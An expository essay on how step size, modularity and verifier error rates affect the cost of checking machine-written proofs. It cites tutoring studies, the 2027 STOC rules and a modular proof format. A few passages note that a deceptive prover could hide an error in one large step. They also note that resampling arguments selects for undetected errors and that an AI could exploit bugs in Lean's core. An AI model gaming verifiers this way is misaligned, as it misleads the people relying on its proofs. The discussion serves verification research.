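# Step size and the cost of checking a machine-written argument

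## What it means to check an argument

Checking an argument means deciding, from what its author has written down, whether the conclusion follows. Referees do this for mathematical proofs, and auditors do it for company accounts. A person used to have to write each argument, which limited the supply, and a hard one usually took far longer to write than to read. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce a ten-page proof in minutes, and a specialist may then need days to decide whether it holds.

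How many days it takes to check an argument depends on its subject and on how it is written. An author can take large steps or small ones, define a term once on page two or repeat the definition where the reader needs it, and leave a claim in prose or put it in a form that a program can check. Each of these choices changes how much work it takes to check the argument, without changing the conclusion.

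### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits printed in it. The solver has to complete it so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A hard sudoku can take an evening to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a few minutes. The checker looks along the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes and confirms that the solver has not changed the printed digits. The checker can do this without any talent for sudoku and without seeing the solver's guesses and dead ends.

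The gap between checking and solving persists as the puzzle grows. On an n-by-n grid, the checker makes 3n inspections of n cells each, or 3n² cell readings in total. That is 243 for the ordinary puzzle and 30,000 for a grid with a hundred rows. No known method *solves* every such grid in a time that grows comparably slowly.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has a class for questions like this. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" both mean at most some polynomial in the size of the question, such as n² or n³. More exactly, a problem L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time program V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

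x is a "yes" instance of L if and only if V accepts (x, w) for some w of length at most p(|x|).

In the sudoku case, x is the unfinished grid, w is the filled-in grid, and V is the procedure that checks the rows, columns and boxes. The definition doesn't limit how much work it takes to find w.

The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without being given w. Whether P equals NP is still an open problem. In a 2018 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of the researchers who responded believed that the two classes differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his own confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a standard NP problem must be, and raised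 it by a point when the two companies released proofs of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The gap between finding and checking is therefore a widely supported conjecture, but finding has already turned out to be somewhat faster than many theorists had assumed.

Sudoku is easier to check than many arguments for two reasons. First, a solver can prove that a solution exists by writing it down. If a puzzle has no solution, nobody knows a method that would give a short proof of that for every such grid. The claim that a piece of software has no security hole often raises the same difficulty. Second, the rules of sudoku fix the form of the answer, whereas the author of a prose argument chooses what to spell out and what to leave to the reader. Logicians can remove that choice by requiring a formal proof, which is written in a symbolic language so exact that a program can check every inference.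 As early as 1956, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a letter whether a machine could find such proofs in linear or quadratic time. He thought that if it could, the discovery of mathematical proofs could be automated.

### Provers, verifiers and their mistakes

Theorists call whoever writes the argument the prover and whoever checks it the verifier. Either one may be a person, a model or a program. Theorists want completeness, which means that the verifier accepts correct arguments that the prover has written properly, and soundness, which means that it rejects wrong arguments, including those written to deceive. The definition of NP already includes both properties, since the verifier accepts at least one argument w for a "yes" instance and none for a "no" instance.

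In practice, verifiers make two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, where they reject something correct, and missed errors, where they accept something wrong. It is easy to avoid either kind by tolerating more of the other. For example, a referee who rejects every paper misses no errors but raises a false alarm on every correct paper.

How far a verdict can be trusted also depends on what share of the submitted arguments are correct. Suppose that a verifier accepts 10% of wrong arguments and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it receives 1,000 arguments and 900 are correct, it accepts 810 correct arguments and 10 wrong ones, so about 99% of the arguments it accepts are correct. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, because people have begun to submit machine-written arguments that they cannot judge themselves. The verifier then accepts 90 correct arguments and 90 wrong ones, so only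 half of the arguments it accepts are correct, even though its error rates have not changed.

The clause about deception in the definition of soundness matters even when nobody intends to deceive. If a model writes twenty different arguments for a false claim, and a verifier independently misses the error in each with a probability of 10%, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Generating arguments until the verifier accepts one therefore selects for errors that this verifier cannot detect.

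### Who does the checking

The most familiar verifier is a bounded reader, a person with limited time, memory or skill who could not have found the argument alone. People fill gaps from their own knowledge, so they can follow terse writing but can also overlook a gap that nothing can fill. Their standard is partly a matter of taste. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, points out that a referee has to decide subjectively whether a proof contains enough detail, even though a proof is supposedly either valid or not. Mathematicians also usually count a proof with small, fixable errors as a proof, though strictly it isn't one.

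A language model weaker than the one that wrote the argument can do some of the same reading. Small models are cheap enough to run on thousands of arguments, and when the strongest available model wrote the argument, there is no stronger one to check it. Researchers can also use a weak model as a stand-in for human readers when they can't afford to hire people to read thousands of arguments. The model often reads a reasoning trace, which is the written series of steps by which another model gets, or appears to get, from a question to an answer. A process reward model is a specialised checker that developers train to score each step of a trace, either as well as or instead of the final answer.

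A proof-checking program accepts only formal proofs and uses a small trusted core to test each inference. It can work on a scale that no person can. When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, the result ran to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used system for formal proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed retracting, while several without one had. He also warned that bugs in Lean's core have in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. The record of retractions is therefore good evidence about honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about an AI that deliberately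 looks for bugs.

### Truth, validity, legibility and faithfulness

People who ask whether an argument is "right" may mean any of four things, and an example of bad arithmetic shows how they differ. Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and writes that cancelling the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom leaves 1/4.

The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because digits can't be cancelled this way. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24, for example, gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Someone who checked only the final answer of the first argument would miss the error, which checking the steps would reveal. A valid argument can also have a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise, as in "Every prime number is odd, 2 is prime, therefore 2 is odd."

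Legibility is how well a given reader can tell from the text whether the argument is correct, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Most adults will see what is wrong with the cancelled sixes, but a child who has just learned the word "cancel" may not. Alpöge's 17.4 million lines are legible to Lean but not to any mathematician. A reader can also tell that an argument is correct without understanding why its conclusion is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

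Faithfulness concerns where the answer came from. The model may have remembered that 16/64 is 1/4, or divided top and bottom by 16, and only afterwards produced the story about the sixes. It may equally have remembered the answer and then written out an impeccable division by 16 that played no part in reaching it. That second text is valid, legible and unfaithful. Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs the value of the fraction can rely on the division, whatever went on inside the model. Someone who wants to predict how the model will handle the next fraction cannot. (The word has a related use for rewriting: a faithful rewrite keeps the content of the original argument, and so does not quietly repair its mistakes.)

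### What counts as cost

The cost of checking is a person's reading time, or the compute a model or program uses, at a fixed rate of missed errors and false alarms. The rate has to be fixed because any reader can halve the time by skimming. Suppose readers take 60 minutes to check a terse proof and 40 to check an expanded version. The expanded version has a lower cost of checking if the readers caught as many errors in it and raised no more false alarms. If they missed twice as many errors, the comparison shows only that they read it less carefully.

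This figure excludes the prover's effort. Asking a busy mathematician for three times as much detail was a serious imposition. A machine can supply that detail easily, so it can make sense to give the prover a lot of extra work to save the verifier a little.

### The 2027 STOC rules

Theoretical computer scientists faced these problems in 2026. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of their leading conferences, and a programme committee of 99 researchers selects its papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes AI tools that make it much easier to write a paper that advances or even solves an important open problem, without needing to understand the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, a fall in quality, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

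STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list showed 1,665 on November 3, the day after the deadline. If three committee members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. Committees also send papers to outside reviewers, but those reviewers come from the same small community.

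Some of the new rules, which the committee calls experiments, restrict what can be submitted. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the contents. Submissions are public, which discourages half-finished drafts and lets reviewers run language models on a paper without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use these models, and the committee expects both to disclose it.

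STOC's call for papers requires authors to set out the merits and main ideas within the first twelve pages. The committee reads most of the rest at its discretion. It may also reject a paper without full review if a reviewer would have to reconstruct the central ideas from an unclear presentation. These rules move work from the verifier to the prover, and the committee can now reject a correct proof solely because it takes too much effort to read.

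The most unusual requirement is a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presenter must be a visible human author, and the video may not correct an error or supply a proof that the paper lacks. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with no video by November 16 counted as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower than 1,665.

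The video tests whether the author understands the paper, not whether the proof is valid. As a test of correctness, it will miss errors when a researcher lucidly explains a flawed argument, and raise false alarms when an author cannot explain a correct machine-written proof. But watching it takes half an hour, while reading the proof takes days, and it serves the conference's other purpose of having people present results they understand. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow welcomed the extra work it creates for anyone generating papers from a few prompts. He thought that faking such a video with AI would be prohibitively expensive, at least for now, but worried that judging papers by their videos would hurt authors who are not native speakers of English. He also noted that recent models have become much better at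 checking proofs if reviewers prompt them correctly, which would let the committee focus on whether a result is worth having.

The same concern also arises in hiring. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) shared a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly.

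Some authors have done the checking themselves. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The problem had been open for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they attribute the main ideas entirely to AI and say that they verified the argument carefully, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

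## Step size: why steps can be too large or too small

A step is a part of an argument that a verifier accepts or rejects as a whole. Its size, or granularity, is the number of elementary inferences it contains. When an author writes "it follows that", all the inferences the reader must make to get from the previous line to the new one belong to a single step.

### One argument at three sizes

Choose any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100. Two of them will have no common factor above 1. An author could prove this in one step:

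> Two of the 51 numbers must be neighbours, so they have no common factor above 1.

A more patient author might use three steps:

1. Split the numbers from 1 to 100 into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on up to (99, 100).
2. There are 50 pairs and 51 chosen numbers, so some pair contains two chosen numbers.
3. Those two numbers differ by 1. Any common factor also divides their difference, so it can only be 1.

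The second step relies on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. An author who wanted to leave almost nothing to the reader could write ten steps:

1. For each k from 1 to 50, let pair k consist of 2k − 1 and 2k.
2. Every whole number from 1 to 100 belongs to exactly one of these 50 pairs.
3. If no pair contained two chosen numbers, there would be at most 50 chosen numbers.
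4. There are 51 chosen numbers, and 51 is greater than 50.
5. So some pair contains two chosen numbers.
6. Call the smaller one m. The larger one is m + 1.
7. Let d be a positive whole number that divides both, so that m = dr and m + 1 = ds for some whole numbers r and s.
8. Subtracting gives 1 = d(s − r).
9. So d divides 1.
10. Only 1 divides 1, so d = 1.

Suppose the author writes 50 wherever the proof should have 51. The claim is now false, because the 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 all share the factor 2. In the one-step version, "two of the 50 numbers must be neighbours" looks as plausible as the original. To catch the error, a reader has to rebuild the missing argument or think of a counterexample. A reader who tries the odd numbers will find that no two are neighbours, but may still believe the conclusion, since 3 and 5 have no common factor.

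In the three-step version, the second step becomes "there are 50 pairs and 50 chosen numbers, so some pair contains two chosen numbers". A reader who pictures one chosen number in each pair will see the problem. In the ten-step version, the fourth line becomes "there are 50 chosen numbers, and 50 is greater than 50". A child or a very simple program could reject that without knowing what the proof is about.

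The reader of the ten-step version also has to check nine other lines, most of them so obvious that the reader may skim. The extra detail helps only if it covers the step containing the error. An author who wanted to hide the mistake could spell out the arithmetic about d in twenty lines and still write "two of the 50 numbers must be neighbours" in one. A verifier who worries about deception should therefore limit the size of the largest step, since the average can be small even when one step is large enough to hide an error.

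### A simple model of the cost

A small model shows why the cheapest step size lies somewhere in the middle. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an argument contains N elementary inferences and the author puts g of them in each step, which makes N/g steps. The reader spends a fixed a seconds on every step, to read it, find the earlier lines it depends on and reach a verdict. The reader also spends b·g^p seconds filling in what the author left out. The number b is lower for more skilled readers. The exponent p is above 1 because a gap twice as wide usually takes more than twice as long to fill: the reader has to find the intermediate claims as well as check them, and there are more routes to try. The total time is

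(N/g)(a + b·g^p) = N(a/g + b·g^(p−1)).

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the cheapest size:

g = (a / (b(p − 1)))^(1/p).

Take p = 2 and a = 8 seconds. The table gives the checking time per inference for three readers.

| Reader | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 | Cheapest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (b = 0.5 s) | 8.5 s | 5 s | 4 s | 4 |
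| Intermediate (b = 2 s) | 10 s | 8 s | 10 s | 2 |
| Novice (b = 8 s) | 16 s | 20 s | 34 s | 1 |

By the same figures, the intermediate reader needs 8 minutes to check an argument with 60 inferences at the best step size, and 10 minutes if the steps are half or twice as large, so a modest misjudgement adds little time. With a larger mismatch, the novice and the expert each take a little more than twice as long on the text that suits the other. The novice needs 16 minutes for a text written in single inferences and 34 for the expert's terser version. The expert needs 4 minutes for the terser version and 8.5 for the novice's.

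The model may also explain why programs and people need different texts. A program does very little fixed work per step, so a is close to zero and the step size that minimizes total work is the smallest possible, one inference. A person has to find their place again at every line, so a is larger and longer steps work better.

Inferences in real arguments vary in difficulty, and a reader bored by tiny steps may start to miss errors, which would make the times in the table incomparable. Researchers can measure the actual curve by giving a verifier the same arguments in chunks of different sizes, as some have done with language models.

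### How false alarms add up

Small steps also make a sound argument more likely to fail if the verifier rejects the whole argument as soon as it rejects one step. If the verifier raises a false alarm on 2% of sound steps, independently each time, a sound argument with n steps passes with probability 0.98^n, which is 55% for 30 steps and 13% for 100. To pass 90% of sound 100-step arguments, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

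Missed errors don't accumulate in the same way. A verifier accepts an argument with one wrong step only if it misses that step, however many sound steps surround it. Cutting an argument into more steps therefore makes this kind of verifier more likely to reject it, even if the argument is correct.

Merging steps may help. If the author combines the 100 steps into 25 and the false-alarm rate stays at 2% per step, the sound argument passes 60% of the time. But larger steps are harder to follow and will probably cause more false alarms. The advantage disappears once the rate reaches 7.8% per merged step, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across four of the original steps.

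The verifier can also recheck any step it flags and reject the step only if it flags it again. If the two checks are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.04%, and 96% of sound 100-step arguments pass. However, the verifier also misses more errors. If it catches a wrong step 90% of the time on a single check, it will flag that step twice only 81% of the time. In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, since a verifier that flags a sound step because it doesn't know a term may flag it again for the same reason. The second check will therefore remove fewer false alarms than this calculation implies.

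### Why tutors reject correct steps

Mathematics tutors judge step size all the time, and researchers at Saarland University in Germany studied how they do it. Their project, Dialog, aimed to build a program that could discuss proofs with students in ordinary language. In the summer of 2005, four experienced tutors took turns playing the program through a computer interface while 37 students worked on exercises. The tutors were a university lecturer, a schoolteacher and two mathematics graduates with teaching experience. They labelled every step a student proposed as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and as too detailed, appropriate or too coarse-grained, and recorded whether it was relevant.

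The exercises dealt with relations, which are sets of ordered pairs. The inverse of a relation R, written R⁻¹, swaps the members of every pair. The composition R∘S joins a pair (x, z) from R to a pair (z, y) from S to make (x, y). One exercise was to prove that (R∘S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹∘R⁻¹. The order reverses, just as a traveller retracing a journey with two legs reverses the second leg first.

Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller (2008), in *Proof step analysis for proof tutoring*, describe a student who assumed that (x, y) belonged to (R∘S)⁻¹ and wrote on the next line that it belonged to S⁻¹∘R⁻¹. The tutor labelled this step correct but too coarse-grained, and replied, "One cannot directly deduce that." The student had skipped five applications of definitions and gone straight to the conclusion of half the exercise. A student who wrongly believed that the order of composition doesn't matter could have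 written the same line, so the tutor needed the intermediate steps to tell whether the reasoning was sound.

Tutors' objections to step size were fairly uncommon. Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire report in *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching* that the tutors labelled an average of 1.92 out of about 25 utterances per session as too detailed or too coarse. Most students apparently had a reasonable sense of what their tutor expected.

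A proof assistant called Ωmega, which the same researchers used to analyse the students' work, could often fill the gaps itself by searching for a chain of up to four inferences that would justify each step. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) reports that, on 144 steps from the relations exercise, Ωmega accepted 113 of the 116 correct steps and rejected all 28 incorrect ones. Its false-alarm rate of 2.6% is low for a single step, but at that rate a correct 30-step proof would pass only about 46% of the time if the failures were independent. Ωmega could also verify many steps that a tutor would still send back, because the tutor was also checking whether the student could justify them.

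### Measuring the size of a step

A step that is hard for a theorem prover's search procedure may be easy for a person, and the reverse, so the time a computer takes to prove a step may be a poor measure of its size. The developers of EPGY, another system for teaching proofs, gave the theorem prover Otter five seconds per step. Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller recount that Otter sometimes accepted what looked like large leaps and failed on steps that looked easy.

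Counting inferences works somewhat better. Schiller and colleagues took 20 steps from the student dialogues and found the shortest proof of each in natural deduction, a standard logical system whose rules each make one small change to the structure of a formula. Steps the tutors considered appropriate needed 5.0 inferences on average, and those they considered too coarse needed 10.3. But the standard deviations were 5.1 and 7.7, so the groups overlapped too much for a simple cut-off to separate them. A second system, based on the psychology of reasoning, gave almost the same results.

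Steps can be too small partly because natural deduction divides reasoning much more finely than people do. Suppose that U is a subset of V and that a is a member of U. Anyone who knows what "subset" means will conclude at once that a is a member of V, but natural deduction needs six inferences to get there. Ωmega instead works at what its developers call the assertion level, where each use of a definition, theorem or lemma counts as one inference, so the subset example takes only one.

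The choice of concepts matters as well as their number. Schiller and colleagues noticed that tutors never objected when a student used the same definition twice in one step, but sometimes did when a student combined different definitions. Their explanation is that the reader has to recall a repeated definition only once. They therefore recorded several features of each step:

- how many assertion-level inferences and how many different concepts it used
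- how many of those concepts the student had already used
- how many concepts the student left unnamed
- whether it introduced a new assumption or split the problem into parts

Naming a concept could make an otherwise unacceptable step acceptable. One tutor rejected a student's final line until the student added that it followed from the definition of composition.

The researchers tested whether these features could predict the tutors' labels by training classifiers on 47 correct steps, of which the tutors had labelled 11 too coarse and one too detailed. They repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the steps and tested on the rest. Calling every step appropriate would have been wrong for 12 of the 47, or 26%. A decision tree was wrong on 13% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.65 (kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). A support vector machine, a more flexible method,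 was wrong on 6.4%, with a kappa of 0.84.

One of the learned rules classified a step as too coarse if it contained more than three inferences, and another if it used more than one concept that was new to the student. The two rules performed about equally well, and neither depended on whether the student had named the concepts. This is weak evidence that naming them makes no difference, because the training data contained only 12 steps of the wrong size.

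Later the researchers replaced the students with a program, so that remarks such as "Can I do it like that?" could not influence the tutor. Schiller and Benzmüller give an example from this setup in *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?*. The proof had reached the statement that, for some z, (x, z) is in R and (z, y) is in S. A mathematician labelled the next step too small when it inverted only the first pair (one inference), appropriate when it inverted both pairs (two inferences), and too big when it finished that whole part of the proof (three inferences).

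The mathematician judged 135 steps, each with one to three inferences. In *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation*, Schiller and Benzmüller (2009) report that one learning method predicted 84.6% of the mathematician's labels, with a kappa of 0.62. Another reached 86.7% and 0.68 after the researchers removed the features tied to particular definitions. Both methods matched the labels well, but the labels came from one person, and the exercises were elementary, with no very large steps.

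Judgements varied more between people. In *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs*, four expert tutors judged steps with a single assertion-level inference to be appropriate 93%, 69%, 83% and 96% of the time. Their agreement was only moderate once the researchers allowed for how often the tutors chose "appropriate". The number of inferences was the best predictor of the labels that at least three of the four shared. *Granularity Analysis for Mathematical Proofs* (2013), which also models four experts' judgements, notes "a degree of subjectivity in assessing step size".

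These studies support the idea that steps can be too large or too small for a particular reader, but they don't measure the cost of checking. The tutors were deciding what a student ought to write, and nobody timed them or counted the errors they missed. The evidence that steps can be too small is weaker. Students seldom wrote steps that the tutors considered too detailed, and most single-inference steps seemed fine to most of the experts.

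### Adapting the steps to the reader

If experts disagree about the right size, an author can produce different versions for different readers. Schiller and Benzmüller used Ωmega to do this automatically. The program first builds a proof in single assertion-level inferences, then works through it and uses a set of rules to classify each accumulated step as too small, appropriate or too big. It leaves out the lines that would make the steps too small.

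The researchers tested the method on a textbook proof that A∩(B∪C) = (A∩B)∪(A∩C), where ∩ gives the members that two sets have in common and ∪ gives the members of either. Ωmega's full proof had 15 inferences. The textbook merged some of them, including three at one point in the second half. The researchers put the textbook's steps in a more natural order and wrote seven rules by hand. With these rules, Ωmega produced a version whose twelve steps matched the reordered textbook proof. The rules had been fitted to this proof, so the match shows only that such rules can describe an author's style. With the same rules, Ωmega also produced a readable proof of a second theorem about sets.

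An earlier system called P.rex let readers move between more and less detailed layers of a proof. This avoids guessing the reader's skill, but somebody still has to decide which layers to offer. For a machine-written argument, both approaches take the prover little work, but the verifier has to make sure that the short and long versions give the same argument. Otherwise a reader might check the detailed proof that 51 numbers are enough and then rely on a summary that has 50 instead.

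### What counts as obvious

A formal proof checker could save authors a lot of work by accepting any obvious inference, but its designers would need an exact definition of "obvious". In a 2003 mailing-list discussion, *formalizing "trivialities"*, the logician Martin Davis pointed to the definition in his 1981 paper *Obvious Logical Inferences*. Roughly, Davis counted an inference as obvious if it can be proved by applying each general premise to only one case.

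Suppose we know that 1 is in a set, and that whenever n is in the set, so is n + 1. By this test, it is obvious that 2 is in the set, because the proof uses the second premise once. It isn't obvious that 5 is in the set, because the proof uses that premise four times. The test limits the kind of search a reader has to do, and it doesn't depend on the speed of a computer.

Davis's test doesn't fully match the tutors' sense of step size, though. Inverting both pairs in the relations proof uses the definition of an inverse twice, so the test would require two steps. The mathematician in the tutoring study preferred to invert both pairs in one step and considered inverting just one too small. People seem to find repeated uses of a definition easier than counting each use as a separate step would suggest.

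Mizar, a system in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, has a notion of obviousness built into its checker. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the inferences that the checker accepts should be neither too strong nor too simple for humans to understand. If an inference is too complicated, the author has to break it down. This limit keeps the checker fast. It also helps human readers, because a more powerful checker would let authors write shorter proofs in which a person might not see why one line follows from another.

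### Which gaps mathematicians accept

Outside formal systems, mathematicians leave gaps on purpose, and philosophers have tried to say which ones are acceptable. In *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, Don Fallis (2003) distinguishes three kinds. An author leaves an *inferential* gap if the argument they have in mind is not a proof. They leave an *enthymematic* gap if they have a complete argument in mind but don't write all of it down, and an *untraversed* gap if they have not directly checked that every statement follows from earlier ones by basic inferences.

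The one-step proof about neighbours could contain any of these gaps. If the author has worked through the pairs but omits them to save space, the gap is enthymematic. If the author assumes that some pigeonhole argument must work and never checks it, the gap is untraversed. If the author has 50 numbers in mind, the gap is inferential. Enthymematic and untraversed gaps can look identical on the page. A referee who knows that an author is careful may reasonably assume the gap is the harmless, enthymematic kind, but has much less reason to assume this when a language model wrote the line.

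It is tempting to define a gap by comparison with a formal proof. Yacin Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, considers three ways to do this and finds problems with each:

- If there is a gap wherever the author has not written out a formal derivation, almost every published proof is full of gaps.
- If there is a gap only where no formal derivation exists, an author could state the axioms, write down the prime number theorem as the next line and have a proof without gaps.
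- If there is a gap wherever a reader could not *routinely* produce the derivation, somebody has to say what "routinely" means, and experience with proof assistants suggests that the work is almost never routine.

The second definition fails because it requires only logical validity, which puts no limit on step size. If the premises imply a theorem, a proof that goes from them to the theorem in one step is valid, however large the step. The third definition is meant to set a limit, but that limit depends on what a particular reader can do.

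Hamami proposes judging an inference by the standards of a mathematical community at a particular time. Euclid's readers, for instance, accepted some inferences from diagrams that modern mathematicians regard as gaps. Standards also vary between courses. *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* notes that a logic course may require students to cite axioms and rules of deduction far more specifically than a calculus course does.

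The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that an acceptable proof should be transferable. According to *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023), this means that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know. On this view, a gap is acceptable if such an expert can fill it without trusting the author. Steps can therefore be large where the background is familiar, but must be smaller where it isn't. The criterion also suits authors with no reputation, because it rules out appeals to reputation.

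Writers need practice to learn which steps experts can fill in. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, by Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, reports interviews with a PhD student and his supervisor about a paper they had written together. The student knew the subject well and could present it clearly, but had no experience of writing for research mathematicians. He and his supervisor spent two years revising his very detailed first draft.

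Even experienced mathematicians can disagree about whether an argument is a proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters, found such disputes, particularly over whether an argument's gaps were substantial. One referee may consider an omission routine while another thinks a proof is missing. They can settle the matter if the author fills the gap. A machine can usually attempt that within minutes, but the referees then have more to read.

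## Self-contained modules: how much context a step needs

A small step can still take a long time to check if it depends on something many pages back. Suppose an author writes on page 2 that n is odd from now on, and concludes on page 30 that n² − 1 is divisible by 8. The step is easy for a reader who remembers page 2, because n² − 1 is (n − 1)(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4. A reader who has forgotten will either have to search 28 pages or wrongly report an error. If the author also reused the letter n on page 17 for a number that can be even, a reader who remembers page 2 but not page 17 will accept a wrong step.

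The cost model in the previous section treated the time it takes to find earlier lines as the same for every step. In a long argument, that time grows with the distance between a step and the lines it relies on. An author can reduce it by dividing the argument into modules, parts that state their own premises and conclusion so that a verifier can check each one alone. Mathematicians already do some of this when they prove a lemma, a smaller result that they use later without repeating its proof. Avigad (2017) argues in *Modularity in Mathematics* that mathematical knowledge as a whole has this kind of structure, with parts that interact only in limited ways, and explores how it helps people gain knowledge. But an ordinary lemma may still begin "with the notation above", so the reader has to go back and find it.

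### What a module contains

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a format called Pseudo-Formalization that makes every part of a proof self-contained. They note that a program can check formal proofs easily because every step has exactly one meaning and the proof is divided into units with explicit premises and conclusions. But translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Pseudo-Formalization keeps the explicit units but lets the author write them in ordinary mathematical English.

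Each module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is the set of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the proof of c. The earlier proof about 51 numbers could have three modules:

| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S contains 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100. | S contains two neighbours, m and m + 1. | Split 1 to 100 into 50 pairs of neighbours. Some pair contains two members of S. |
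| B | The positive whole number d divides both m and m + 1. | d = 1 | d divides their difference, which is 1. |
| C | S contains 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100. | Two members of S have no common factor above 1. | Apply A to S, then B to the two neighbours. |

A verifier can check B without knowing anything about S or the number 51. To check C, it may assume the conclusions of A and B, but it has to confirm that their premises hold where C uses them. If the author wrote 50 instead of 51 only in C, the verifier would see that A doesn't apply to a set of 50 numbers. If the author wrote 50 in both A and C, A's proof would fail.

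Barkallah and colleagues attach two structures to the list of modules. One is a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion it uses, so here C has arrows to A and B. The graph must not contain loops. Otherwise the proofs of two lemmas could rely on each other, and each would pass a check that assumed the other lemma was true.

The other structure records inherited scope. An author who writes "in this section, let S be a vector space" doesn't want to repeat it in every lemma, so a module can inherit premises from a parent, which can inherit from its own parent. The module's proof may use everything along that chain. No module has more than one parent, since two parents could give the same symbol different meanings. In the example about n, a reader on page 30 could use the chain to check whether n was the odd number from page 2 or the new one from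 page 17.

### Why the context stays small

An author could follow these rules and still put a whole proof into one module. Barkallah and colleagues therefore define a *good* Pseudo-Formal proof by two further conditions. In every module, the premises, conclusion and proof must each be at most L characters long, and chains of inheritance must have at most D levels. Neither L nor D may depend on n, the number of modules.

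They prove that a language model of fixed size can carry out the checks on such a proof in about n calls, and that the text it needs for each call is at most a constant times

L(L + D + 1).

The bound comes from counting what the verifier has to see. The module's own text is at most 3L characters, and its ancestors' premises add at most DL. Naming another module takes at least one character, so the module can cite at most L others, whose premises and conclusions add at most 2L². None of these terms contains n.

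Real modules need far less context than the L² term allows, because that term covers a proof made up entirely of citations. Suppose that each module's premises, conclusion and proof take up 500 characters each, and that a module has two ancestors and cites three others. The verifier then needs 1,500 characters for the module, 1,000 for the inherited premises and 3,000 for the cited statements, for a total of 5,500. This total doesn't depend on how many modules the whole proof has.

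The theorem limits how much the verifier must read at once, but the total may go up. A thousand of these modules contain 1.5 million characters, and checking them one at a time means reading 5.5 million, because the verifier rereads many statements. This is worthwhile if the verifier makes fewer mistakes on short texts. Barkallah and colleagues expect that it will, because of context rot, the decline in a language model's performance as its input gets longer. The theorem doesn't show that a model will find more errors, and it applies only once somebody has written a good modular proof.

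### From a prose proof to a verdict

Most proofs arrive as prose, so Barkallah and colleagues use a language model to convert them. Their method has four stages:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as a theorem supported by propositions and lemmas. It then compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any discrepancies it finds.
2. **Block checking.** The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the module, the premises it inherits and the statements of the modules it cites, but not their proofs.
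3. **Calibration.** The model compares the reported errors with the original proof. It discards those that the translation introduced and those too minor to matter at the strictness the user has chosen.
4. **Repetition.** The researchers run these stages several times and reject the proof if any run rejects it.

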